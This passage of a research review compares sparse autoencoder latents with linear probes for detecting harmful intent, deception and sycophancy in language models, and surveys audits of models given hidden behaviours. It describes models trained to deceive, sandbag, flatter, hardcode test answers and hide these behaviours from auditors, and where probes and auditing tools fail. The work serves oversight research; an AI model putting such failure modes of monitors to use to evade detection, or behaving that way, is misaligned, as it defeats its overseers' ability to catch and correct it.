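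Other researchers did change the same model's answers with deception latents. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) steered Llama 3.3 70B with several Goodfire latents for deception and roleplay at a time. This changed the model's claims to be conscious and its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The two studies' results are compatible, because answering a factual question takes different computations from hiding a role in a game, and the game study steered mostly with single latents.

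### A refusal latent that controlled the answer

Anthropic has a clear case where suppressing one latent did work. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it answered all of them correctly. When a sentence before each question suggested that the user would do harm with the answer, Claude withheld answers it could otherwise give, and its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the level of guessing.

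The researchers used latents from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. They first checked whether the harmful sentence had changed which option Claude represented as correct. It apparently hadn't, because a latent for correct answers was still more active on the correct option than on the wrong one in 93% of cases. The change was in the attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Certain heads normally attend to the correct option and pass it on, but after a harmful sentence they often attended to the wrong one.

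One latent interfered strongly with these heads. On ordinary text, it fired where an assistant noticed harm in a request and offered an alternative, so the team called it "refuse and redirect". Suppressing it raised accuracy from 48.1% to 93%. Suppressing it only where it entered some of the middle-layer heads had the same effect, which is good evidence that the latent acted through those heads.

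Unlike the search in the Secret Agenda study, this one started with a behaviour Goel and colleagues could switch on and off. They traced which parts of the model produced it, then looked for latents that acted on those parts. The chosen latent's label came from other text and fitted the behaviour, but they didn't choose the latent by its label alone. They also had a correct answer for every question, so they could tell whether steering had restored the correct answer or merely changed the answer.

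Even here, intervening on a second latent in the same mechanism had mixed results. The refusal latent interacted with latents that detect harm. Amplifying the main harm-detection latent on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%, but suppressing it on the correct option didn't consistently restore the correct answer. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model may spread harm detection over many layers and several latents, so that suppressing one leaves the others active. They also found that activity the crosscoder failed to reconstruct interacted with the refusal latent, so part of the mechanism has no latent to label. They present these as early results of the kind shared at a lab meeting, and we can't tell from 129 questions about one behaviour how often a single latent will be enough.

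## Testing the latents against a linear probe

Steering shows whether a latent affects behaviour. An auditor who wants to use the latent as an alarm also needs to know whether it detects the behaviour, and whether it does so better than a linear probe. Several groups compared the two in 2025, and the probes usually performed better.

### Two classifiers on the same activations

A fair comparison gives both methods the same labelled examples and the same layer's activations. The linear probe scores an activation vector as $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b$. The SAE probe first runs $\mathbf{x}$ through the encoder and then uses only $k$ of the latents:

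$$s_k(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i \in I} v_i\, f_i(\mathbf{x}) + c$$

Here $I$ is the set of $k$ chosen latents, usually the ones whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples. Training fits the weights $v_i$ and the offset $c$. With $k = 1$, the probe uses a single latent as a detector.

The SAE probe could do worse because $k$ latents are too few, or because the dictionary has lost some of the information in $\mathbf{x}$. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ helps to distinguish these causes. Its score is

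$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{x}} + b = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{w}_i) + b'$$

where $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$ and $b'$ includes the decoder's offset. This probe can draw on all $m$ latents, so if it still does worse than a probe on $\mathbf{x}$, the limit on $k$ isn't the reason.

Researchers hoped that SAE probes would outperform linear probes on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. A linear probe has thousands of weights and can pick up accidental patterns in the training set, while a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to do so. Researchers didn't expect an advantage on data similar to the training data, where a linear probe can fit the labels directly.

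### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this hope in a March 2025 post by trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some prompts included a jailbreak, wording designed to get round a model's safety training. The labels depended only on the request, so a harmful prompt kept its label even if the model complied.

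The training set combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The team added jailbreaks to some of the harmful prompts and made some harmful-looking prompts innocuous, for example by asking only how many words they contained. The OOD set used different sources and alterations.

| | Training and validation | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | "AIM", two role-play prompts, an adversarial suffix | "Evil confidant", "Pliny" |
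| Innocuous alterations | Count the words; ignore one instruction in a list | Repeat in capitals; list synonyms |
| Examples | 4,046 and 1,014 | 3,850 |

At layer 20, the linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the OOD set. Single latents couldn't fit even the training data. Small groups of latents could, although the post is inconsistent about how many were needed. Its summary gives a $k$ of about 20, while its results section says that five or more latents largely closed the gap. These groups also worked on new examples of the same kind but, contrary to the team's prediction, transferred less well to the OOD set than the linear probe did.

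The probe on the reconstruction scored 0.0018 AUROC lower than the probe on raw activations on in-distribution test data, and 0.048 lower on the OOD set. Its OOD score of about 0.95 means that it ranks roughly one in 20 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts the wrong way round, compared with about one in 1,000 for the probe on raw activations. An auditor who tested the dictionary only on in-distribution data would have seen almost none of this loss.

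Smith and colleagues suspected that the dictionary's training data caused the problem. The original Gemma Scope dictionaries for the chat model were trained on its activations on general text, with no conversations. Further training on conversations made the best single latents more accurate and reduced the reconstruction probe's OOD loss to 0.039, though its in-distribution loss rose slightly to 0.0024. The team estimated that this extra training closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Training new dictionaries entirely on conversations worked about equally well, and adding the probe's own training prompts to the dictionaries' training data made no significant difference.

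This is strong evidence about one concept at one layer of one model. The team didn't think this result alone was enough to change direction, but together with other negative results it led them to give SAE research a lower priority.

### The same comparison on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising basketball players or guessing whether a headline ran on the front page. They used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and checked the main results on Llama 3.1 8B. Each SAE probe used 16 or 128 latents from a dictionary of about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million.

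They wanted to know whether SAE probes would help someone who already had good methods. For each task, they trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, kept the one that did best on validation data, and recorded its score on test data. They then added SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the selection. They call this the "quiver of arrows" method because it treats each kind of classifier as an arrow and measures how much adding another changes the test score.

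The method guards against a mistake that the two lead authors, Kantamneni and Engels, nearly made. In a separate account of the project, they describe early wins for SAEs on noisy datasets, found by taking each method's highest test score. The wins disappeared when they had to choose a method from validation scores, as a real user would.

With plenty of balanced data, the selection procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and Engels then made the tasks harder, because a few meaningful latents ought to help most when the data are poor. They cut the training set to as few as two examples and the share of positives to as little as 5%. The procedure then picked SAE probes for up to 40 tasks, but the average score still didn't improve. They also flipped up to half of the labels. Corrupted validation data can't be used to select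 a method, so here they compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression, the standard linear probe, and again found no advantage for the SAE probe.

Eight tasks had test data of a different kind from the training data, and logistic regression usually transferred better than the latents. One of these tasks was to detect the phrase "living room", first in English and then in French. The best latent's label, "mentions of living rooms", didn't specify a language, but the latent didn't fire on the French phrase at all, so its AUROC fell from 0.99 in English to 0.64 in French.

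These probes use only the last token of each prompt, which could put SAEs at a disadvantage if the evidence is spread over a longer text. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used each latent's highest activation across the prompt. The share of datasets on which SAE probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. When the researchers added a baseline probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily, the share fell to 8.7%.

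Newer SAE designs didn't clearly help either. Probing scores rose slightly across eight designs, from the 2023 original to Matryoshka, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

### Where the latents helped

Anthropic had published a more favourable result in October 2024, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers on latents and on raw activations to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. They included extra biology text in the dictionaries' training data, and used each latent's highest activation across the prompt as input to the latent classifier. On prompts translated into other languages or encoded in base64, the latent classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.90 for the raw-activation classifier. On prompts written by people, the raw-activation classifier did slightly better.

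The 0.06 advantage may come partly from a weak baseline. As Kantamneni and colleagues point out, Anthropic also took the highest value of each raw dimension across the prompt, and a single dimension seldom has a meaning of its own. They couldn't test this on Anthropic's data because they didn't have it.

The Anthropic team had more success using the latents to find faults in its training data. One important latent pushed the classifier towards "harmless" whenever a prompt gave instructions for academic formatting, such as a word count. The correlation was spurious, because harmless prompts in the synthetic data happened to contain such instructions more often. The researchers wrote three endings in that style and attached each to 300 harmful prompts. Both classifiers, including the raw classifier, which used no latents, then rated almost all of the 900 new prompts as harmless. Endings based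 on the raw classifier's largest weights, such as "Thanks so much for your help!", were far less effective.

Google DeepMind found a similar fault. One of the latents that best separated its two datasets seemed to fire on question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the main comparison. The linear probe would presumably have learned these patterns if they had remained, so its OOD score of 0.999 partly reflects a dataset cleaned with the help of SAEs.

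Linear probes can also reveal such faults, but with more effort. In a task that separated human writing from ChatGPT's, a latent for punctuation had an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop. Kantamneni and colleagues found the same fault by running their linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it scored highest. The two lead authors still found the latents considerably easier to use. They also suspect that the linear probe would miss a spurious pattern that was only the second or third strongest. So it makes sense for an auditor to read the top latents before training a probe, and to fix the examples if those latents concern formatting or topic.

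### Deception and sycophancy

None of these experiments tests a model that deceives. Much of the evidence for harmful intent is in the text of the user's request, but a model's lie may look like an ordinary answer, because whether it is a lie depends on how it relates to the information the model has.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained linear probes in 2025 to tell honest from deceptive responses by Llama 3.3 70B. The probes reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on Apollo's test sets. Its deception datasets included concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). Apollo also tried SAE probes. Smith and colleagues report that the linear probes did better, but don't say by how much.

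Both methods did much worse in a 2026 comparison. *Beyond Liars' Bench* trained probes on 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. The table gives the AUROC of logistic regression on Gemma-2-27B.

| Kind of lie in the test | Raw activations | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about itself, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 |
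| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The two columns are close, but a tie is weak evidence about which method is better when both are near chance or below it. In a more informative test, the researchers asked the model whether its last response had been deceptive, then trained and tested new probes on the activations at that point, using separate halves of each test set. AUROCs rose to between 0.61 and 0.92 for both raw activations and latents, and the two never differed by more than 0.03. The dictionary preserved most of the usable information in this case.

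*A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) reports that sycophancy probes on SAE latents were less accurate than those on raw activations in two Gemma 2 models. The SAE probes were easier to interpret because they had large weights on a few latents and almost no weight on the rest.

A linear probe can classify sycophancy accurately without a dictionary. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a probe sorted examples from Llama 3.1 8B as rejecting, neutral or sycophantic with 95.3% accuracy at layer 5. Layer 5 is early in the 32-layer model, so the probe may be relying more on the wording of the examples than on anything like a decision to flatter.

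The evidence for using linear probes rather than SAE probes is therefore strong for properties of text such as harmful intent. For deception and sycophancy, the evidence comes from only a few comparisons, in which SAE probes did about as well as linear probes or worse.

### What the gap shows about non-canonical latents

The experiments don't establish that non-canonical latents are the reason SAE probes do worse than linear probes. The Gemma Scope dictionaries share a seed, so comparing them can't show how much a probe's accuracy depends on the seed. They do differ in width, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that width made little difference to SAE probes on ordinary test data, while a higher L0 improved the probes. Two dictionaries can divide the same information differently, and a probe with 128 latents can often recombine it.

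Good performance from an SAE probe isn't evidence that the SAE's latents are canonical. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, partly random dictionaries scored 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones.

How a dictionary divides a concept can matter a great deal on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. For example, suppose a dictionary has split harmful intent into one latent for each kind of jailbreak. A harmful prompt of kind $i$ has activations $\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{u}_i$, where $\mathbf{h}$ is common to all harmful prompts and $\mathbf{u}_i$ is specific to that kind. The vectors $\mathbf{h}$ and $\mathbf{u}_i$ are all perpendicular to one another and have length 1, and harmless prompts have zero activations. The training set contains equal numbers of kinds 1 and 2, and the test set contains kind 3.

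The latents for kinds 1 and 2 separate the training data perfectly, so a sparse probe uses them. It gives no weight to the latent for kind 3, which never fired in training. If only that latent fires on a test prompt, the prompt gets the same score as a harmless one. Now take a linear probe whose direction runs from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one:

$$\mathbf{w} = \mathbf{h} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{u}_1 + \mathbf{u}_2)$$

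The linear probe gives harmful training prompts a score of 1.5, harmless prompts 0, and prompts of kind 3 a score of 1. With a threshold of 0.75, halfway between the training scores, it detects the new jailbreak. A sparse probe would also detect it if the dictionary had a single latent along $\mathbf{h}$.

In this example, splitting prevents the sparse probe from transferring, even though the dictionary contains all the information. The "living room" latent seems to be a real case, since it was nearly perfect on English training data but useless for French. We don't know whether the same thing happened with DeepMind's held-out jailbreaks.

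A linear probe also avoids the seed problem. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on squared weights has a single best solution, so two auditors with the same activations, labels and settings will get the same direction, apart from small numerical differences. But they can get different probes if they collect different examples.

In a public exchange about the DeepMind post, Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to using sparse probing as a test of dictionaries. He argued that even a perfect decomposition might not make sparse probes generalise better than dense ones. He thought the experiments instead test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, replied that he would have accepted sparse probes doing slightly worse, but that a large gap implies a failure to find the right concepts.

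The gap between the probe and the latents is good evidence that these dictionaries have no convenient latent for harmful intent, which matters to an auditor who wants to detect it. But because even a perfect dictionary might have done worse than the probe, the gap is only weak evidence about whether a canonical dictionary exists.

### Four explanations for the gap

Smith and colleagues list four possible reasons why their SAE probes transferred badly, and guess that several apply at once:

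- Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few features, in which case even a perfect dictionary would need many latents.
- The dictionary may have learned the relevant features badly.
- It may lack some of them altogether.
- It may represent spurious patterns just as well as real ones, so a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the real ones.

A linear probe can outperform SAE latents even when the concept is simple. Every feature in *SynthSAEBench* is a single direction by construction, yet latents from the best SAE reached a mean F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for linear probes. The SAEs had 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, so they had to leave features out or mix them. Harmful intent may still be a complex concept, but we can't conclude that from the gap alone.

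The loss of 0.048 in the reconstruction probe points to missing or distorted information, because that probe could use every latent. In Anthropic's biology study, a classifier trained only on the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct did about as well as one trained on the latents. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty makes latents fire too weakly, which leaves a trace of each one in the error. If so, the error contains useful information even about features the dictionary includes.

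To test whether spurious latents caused the drop in AUROC from in-distribution to OOD data, Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight latents by relevance to each task, then removed the least relevant. This raised the OOD AUROC by 0.024 on the living-room task and by 0.052 on a task about matching questions with answers. Both gains were much smaller than the drop, so they concluded that spurious latents weren't the main cause.

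Choosing directions carefully helped much more in a study of deception. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained linear probes on role-playing scenarios with Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on other kinds of deception. AUROC was 0.706 for reports that concealed insider trading and 0.606 for sandbagging. They then limited the probe to about 15 principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the training activations vary most. They chose the components using labelled examples of the new deception, but still fitted the weights on role-playing. AUROC rose to 0.929 and 0.832, so the activations did contain a transferable signal, and the ordinary probe had used the wrong directions.

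Yoo and Skapars also tried choosing components without any labels from the new task. They had a language model describe each component from its most extreme examples and predict whether the contrast would carry over to other settings. This recovered 78% of the improvement for insider trading and 25% for sandbagging. Marks considers this kind of task, in which people use their understanding to keep or exclude directions, a fair test of interpretability. The test would be worth repeating with latents, which Yoo and Skapars didn't use.

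An experiment based on their method would distinguish between the four explanations for harmful intent. It needs labelled examples from the out-of-distribution set, with half held out for testing.

1. Train one linear probe on the reconstructions of the OOD examples and another on their raw activations. If the first is clearly worse, the dictionary has lost relevant information.
2. Choose $k$ latents with the OOD labels, but fit their weights on the original training data. If the probe now transfers, suitable latents existed and the ordinary selection had preferred spurious ones.
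3. Train SAE probes on both kinds of data together, increasing $k$, and repeat this with dictionaries of several widths and seeds. If a few latents are enough in some dictionaries but not in others, the concept is fairly simple and the remaining dictionaries have learned it badly. If every dictionary needs many latents, the concept probably isn't a simple function of a few features.

The third step uses the fact that latents change with the seed. With only one dictionary, an auditor can't tell a complicated concept from a simple one that the dictionary has split up.

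### What a probe leaves open

A linear probe needs labelled examples, and an auditor may have only a few confirmed cases of misbehaviour. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) studied this situation with spam and with dishonest answers by Llama 3.3 70B. With 1 to 10 positive examples, training on hundreds of negatives worked better than training on as many negatives as positives. It raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.055 on dishonesty and 0.045 on spam.

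Doubling the number of positives with spam written by a language model also helped, about as much as doubling them with real spam. Using generated spam to multiply the positives by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, probably because they began to learn the style of the generated text. The researchers warn that success with spam doesn't guarantee success with new and complex forms of misalignment.

The labels also determine what the probe detects. In the honesty data, an answer counts as dishonest if the model gives it under pressure after answering the same question correctly in a neutral setting. A probe trained on such cases may miss a model that misleads by omission. A definition can also transfer badly. The AUROC of 0.35 in the last row of the deception table means that the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than false denials of hazardous knowledge. On another model,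 Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, the AUROC was 0.13. Reversing that probe's score would give 0.87, but an auditor would need labelled examples of this kind of lie to know to reverse it.

Errors in the labels also affect the probe. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a majority of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. On the sentences with disputed labels, a single latent for ungrammatical text matched the majority considerably more often than logistic regression did. Over the whole dataset, the two were about equally accurate. The autoencoder learned the latent without labels, so the errors couldn't distort it, although the researchers needed labels to find it among a million others.

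Even an accurate probe doesn't show what the model uses to produce its answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B, which they had instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They ranked latents by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each latent. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

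Removing 16 latents that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the model's answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed 1%. Nearly all the answers that changed when the shared latents were removed went from "True" to "False", whichever was correct, so removing them didn't make the model honest. An auditor who wants to explain a lie as well as detect it therefore has to intervene on the model, whether the candidate explanation is a probe's direction or a latent.

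Auditors can't train a probe for a behaviour they haven't thought to label. If they don't know what might be hidden in the model, they have to search without labels, whereas the comparisons above all started from a concept someone had already named.

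## Searching for a hidden behaviour that nobody has named

An auditor who can't name the behaviour has nothing to train a probe on, but can still download an SAE, run the model on some prompts and read the labels of the latents that fire. This is the kind of audit where SAEs are most likely to be more useful than probes.

### The argument for discovery

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) explains the mixed results on SAEs by distinguishing known from unknown concepts. SAEs did worse than simple baselines when researchers specified a concept in advance and tried to detect it or steer with it, but they did better when researchers wanted to find out which concepts mattered.

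The main example is a study of reader engagement with news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the latents that best predicted engagement, and had a language model label them. They used these labels as hypotheses about what attracts readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or prompting a language model did, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

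Another example is a study of how a model writes rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began the second line, which suggested that it plans the rhyme. Interventions on the model supported this.

Peng, Movva and colleagues also argue that unreliable latents do less harm in discovery. If a latent suggests that headlines about protest attract readers, researchers can label the headlines for protest themselves and check, so it no longer matters that the latent missed some of them. This is a good answer for latents that miss examples or have inaccurate labels. It doesn't address missing latents, because nobody will think to check a concept that no latent suggests.

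The headline researchers also had an engagement figure for every headline, which they used to choose which latents to read. Most auditors have no such figure. An auditor with thousands of active latents then has to rank them some other way, so the headline study is only modest evidence that SAEs can find hidden behaviours.

Training data can help with the ranking. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) recounts an earlier auditing game in which human teams found a model's hidden objective partly by inspecting active latents. The successful teams could also search the model's training data, and some looked for latents that were highly active on suspicious documents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that worked in a similar way, using interpretability tools to guess that a model recommended bottled water too often,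 then confirming this by checking the model's behaviour.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested many auditing tools on the same set of models. Each model was a copy of Llama 3.3 70B given one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others need a trigger. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another is sceptical of AI regulation when a user brings up specific legislation.

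They implanted each behaviour in two ways. Transcript training used 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. Document training used 40,000 synthetic documents about PRISM-4, a fictional model with the behaviour. Llama then played the part of PRISM-4.

Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues also trained them not to, using two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used transcripts with the confessions edited out. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and it worked better. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of implanting them and two ways of preventing confession gave 56 models.

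The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made 10 guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run succeeded if a language model judged any of them correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for each target model and tool.

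The SAE tool worked in five steps:

1. Run the target model on 50 generic investigation prompts, the same for every model.
2. Record the activations at layer 50.
3. Encode them with a dictionary that Goodfire had published for the original Llama 3.3 70B, and keep the 50 most active latents on each token.
4. Have Claude Haiku 4.5 read the labels and discard latents for grammar and other low-level properties.
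5. Have it score how well the remaining latents on each token fit a common theme, and discard tokens that score below 0.4.

The agent then received the labels that were left. It couldn't run the tool on prompts of its own.

### What the tools added

The best tools needed no access to the target model's activations. They prompted it in unusual ways, such as making it continue raw text, write the user's next message, or finish a reply someone else started. In the "scaffolded" versions, a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs and the tool ran them all.

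| Tool, in addition to chat | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Unusual prompting, unscaffolded | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded completion of a started reply | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user messages | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text continuation | 58.0% |

SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four types of model. The five tools that read or change activations had an average success rate of 46.9% on models trained with documents and SFT, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models trained with transcripts and SFT, these tools made almost no difference. On KTO models, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. On models trained with transcripts and KTO, the hardest type, no tool of any kind beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

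SAEs did help in one case, the model opposed to AI regulation. The agent identified it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE tool. The tool listed latents for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias showed. This gain is probably real, because the latents concerned the right topic. But it was the most favourable SAE result that Sheshadri and colleagues chose to describe. If the tool had no effect, a gain this large would still occur in just under 1% of such comparisons, so one could arise by chance among the 56 models. The model was also one of 12 used to choose the tool's settings, including the threshold of 0.4. Two of the scaffolded prompting tools found the same behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

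The results are from a second round of experiments. An error in the KTO data had taught some models to write the user's next message after their own, so the researchers corrected the data, retrained those models and reran all the experiments. In the first release, the success rate with chat alone was about 37%.

AuditBench probably makes the search easier than it is in practice, because its score does not penalise the nine or more wrong guesses. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) shows that false alarms can be a serious problem. A language model auditor read answers from the original Llama 70B, which has no implanted behaviour, and reached the correct conclusion, that nothing was hidden, in only about half of its attempts.

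### Evidence that the agent did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. They told a language model what the hidden behaviour was, showed it the tool's outputs one at a time, and asked whether each was strong evidence of that behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but didn't help the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap.

One cause was that agents underused their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered unscaffolded text continuation, the agent never used it. Underuse is less likely to explain the results with the SAE tool, which returns everything in a single call.

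Tools could also distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating these false confessions. A long list of SAE labels creates a similar problem, because the agent has to pick out the relevant ones without knowing what it is looking for.

Finally, the agent sometimes had the right evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the test cases. The SAE tool listed a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for hardcoding. Recognising evidence for a known behaviour is much easier than guessing the behaviour from the evidence, so a tool's score can be misleadingly high when the tool is evaluated without the agent.

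Rebuilding a tool can change its score substantially. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) replaced AuditBench's honesty steering with a new method and new contrast examples. On the models trained with documents, the success rate rose from 35–39% to 83–91%, compared with 42–44% for an agent without steering. A poor result from one SAE tool therefore doesn't show that dictionaries can't help. In an online discussion of *AuditBench*, one reader called the results a meaningful negative update on interpretability for auditing, and another replied that they count mostly against current methods.

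Interpretability tools also failed to help in a test on behaviours that nobody had implanted. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), agents read a transcript and judged whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Some agents also had an SAE or a tool that describes activations in words. Anthropic found that none of these agents did better than an agent with only the transcript. This is weaker evidence about discovery, because the agents were given the hypothesis to test.

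### How much of the failure is the dictionary's fault

In the programming example, the dictionary had a relevant latent and the filters kept it, so a missing latent can't explain the failure. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried the logit lens, which converts activations directly into predictions of the next word without using a dictionary. It gave little benefit either on the same layer and the same 50 prompts, which is another reason to doubt that the dictionary was the main problem.

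The prompts may be a bigger problem. A model that flatters only Anthropic researchers need not represent flattery when it answers a generic question, so even a canonical dictionary could show nothing. None of the tools that use activations helped the agent find this behaviour. Scaffolded user messages helped in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, because the target model generated fictional users who worked at Anthropic. Similarly, when Szablewski and colleagues tested SAEs on small Gemma models with implanted habits, the results on prompts unrelated to the habit were so noisy that the team left SAEs out of its main comparison.

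Still, the dictionary could have contributed in three ways.

Goodfire trained the dictionary on the original Llama, so it may lack directions that fine-tuning added. Suppose fine-tuning adds a component of length 2 in a new direction, and the closest latent has a cosine similarity of 0.3 to it. That latent's input rises by about 0.6. If it needs a rise of 1 to fire, the tool shows no change. Even if it fired at the ideal strength, it would capture only 9% of the new component's squared length. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), which applied dictionaries of three widths to fine-tuned copies of a Gemma model, argues that any change in the latents must reflect a change in the model, because the dictionary stays fixed. That is correct, but the model can also change without changing the latents.

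The sparse autoencoder was tested at only one width and with one seed. The latents that helped with AI regulation represented the topic, so the agent had to chat with the model to discover its opinion. A different width or seed might have divided the same activations differently, producing a latent for opposing regulation, or no latent for either the topic or the opinion.

**The theme filter may favour concepts that the dictionary has split into several latents.** A token has an obvious theme if five of its latents are about regulation. But if another dictionary represents regulation with one broad latent, alongside 49 unrelated ones on the same token, the token may score below 0.4 and the filter would discard it. Whether the agent receives this evidence could therefore depend on the dictionary.

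A better dictionary might achieve little on its own. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an audit finds a hidden behaviour only if five steps succeed: the dictionary has a suitable latent, the latent is among the most active on the chosen prompts, the filters keep it, the agent notices it, and the agent forms the right hypothesis. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the audit succeeds 33% of the time. A perfect dictionary would raise this to 41%.

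AuditBench's models make it possible to measure the real losses, because the researchers know each hidden behaviour. An experiment could have four parts.

1. **Test the dictionary with the answer known.** Run a model on prompts that trigger its behaviour and on matched prompts that don't. Train a linear probe and a k-sparse probe on half of the examples and test them on the other half. If only the linear probe works, the dictionary has no convenient latents for the behaviour.
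2. **Change the dictionary.** Repeat the test after training the dictionary further on the fine-tuned model, and again with new dictionaries of several widths and seeds. An improvement from further training would point to a mismatch between dictionary and model. If the results differ widely between seeds, the cause is that the latents aren't unique.
3. **Follow the best latents through the tool.** Record whether they fire on the 50 generic prompts, whether they are in the top 50, and which filter removes them.
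4. **Test the agent alone.** Put the right label in a list of unrelated ones and see whether the agent finds the behaviour.

The experiment should include the original Llama to count false alarms, and confirm that each fine-tuned model reliably shows its behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model than Llama. Only 7 showed their behaviour in more than half of their responses to trigger prompts and clearly more often than the original Qwen.

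### Comparing a model with its earlier self

AuditBench's SAE tool ranked latents by how strongly they fired, so it could list many that were just as active in the original Llama. An auditor who has the model from before fine-tuning can instead rank latents by how much their activity changed.

OpenAI ran such a search in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). GPT-4o began to misbehave in unrelated conversations after it was fine-tuned on incorrect advice in one area, such as health. The researchers applied one dictionary of 2.1 million latents, trained on GPT-4o's pre-training data, to the model before and after fine-tuning. They ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen, steered with the top 1,000, and kept the 10 that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The strongest latent fired mostly on quotes from morally questionable characters. Amplifying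 this "toxic persona" latent made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

This is good evidence that a dictionary made before fine-tuning can explain what fine-tuning did, at least when fine-tuning strengthens something the model already represents. Steering was essential, because only two of the final 10 latents were among the 50 that had risen most, and one ranked 573rd. However, the researchers already had prompts that produced the misbehaviour and a grader to measure it. They found its cause, whereas AuditBench's agent had to find the behaviour itself.

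*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found a similar pattern in four models. Between 7% and 27% of latents changed, and a small fraction accounted for most of the change. In every model, the latents that rose included ones for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay. Agreement on such categories doesn't require the individual latents to match, so a finding about categories should depend less on the choice of dictionary.

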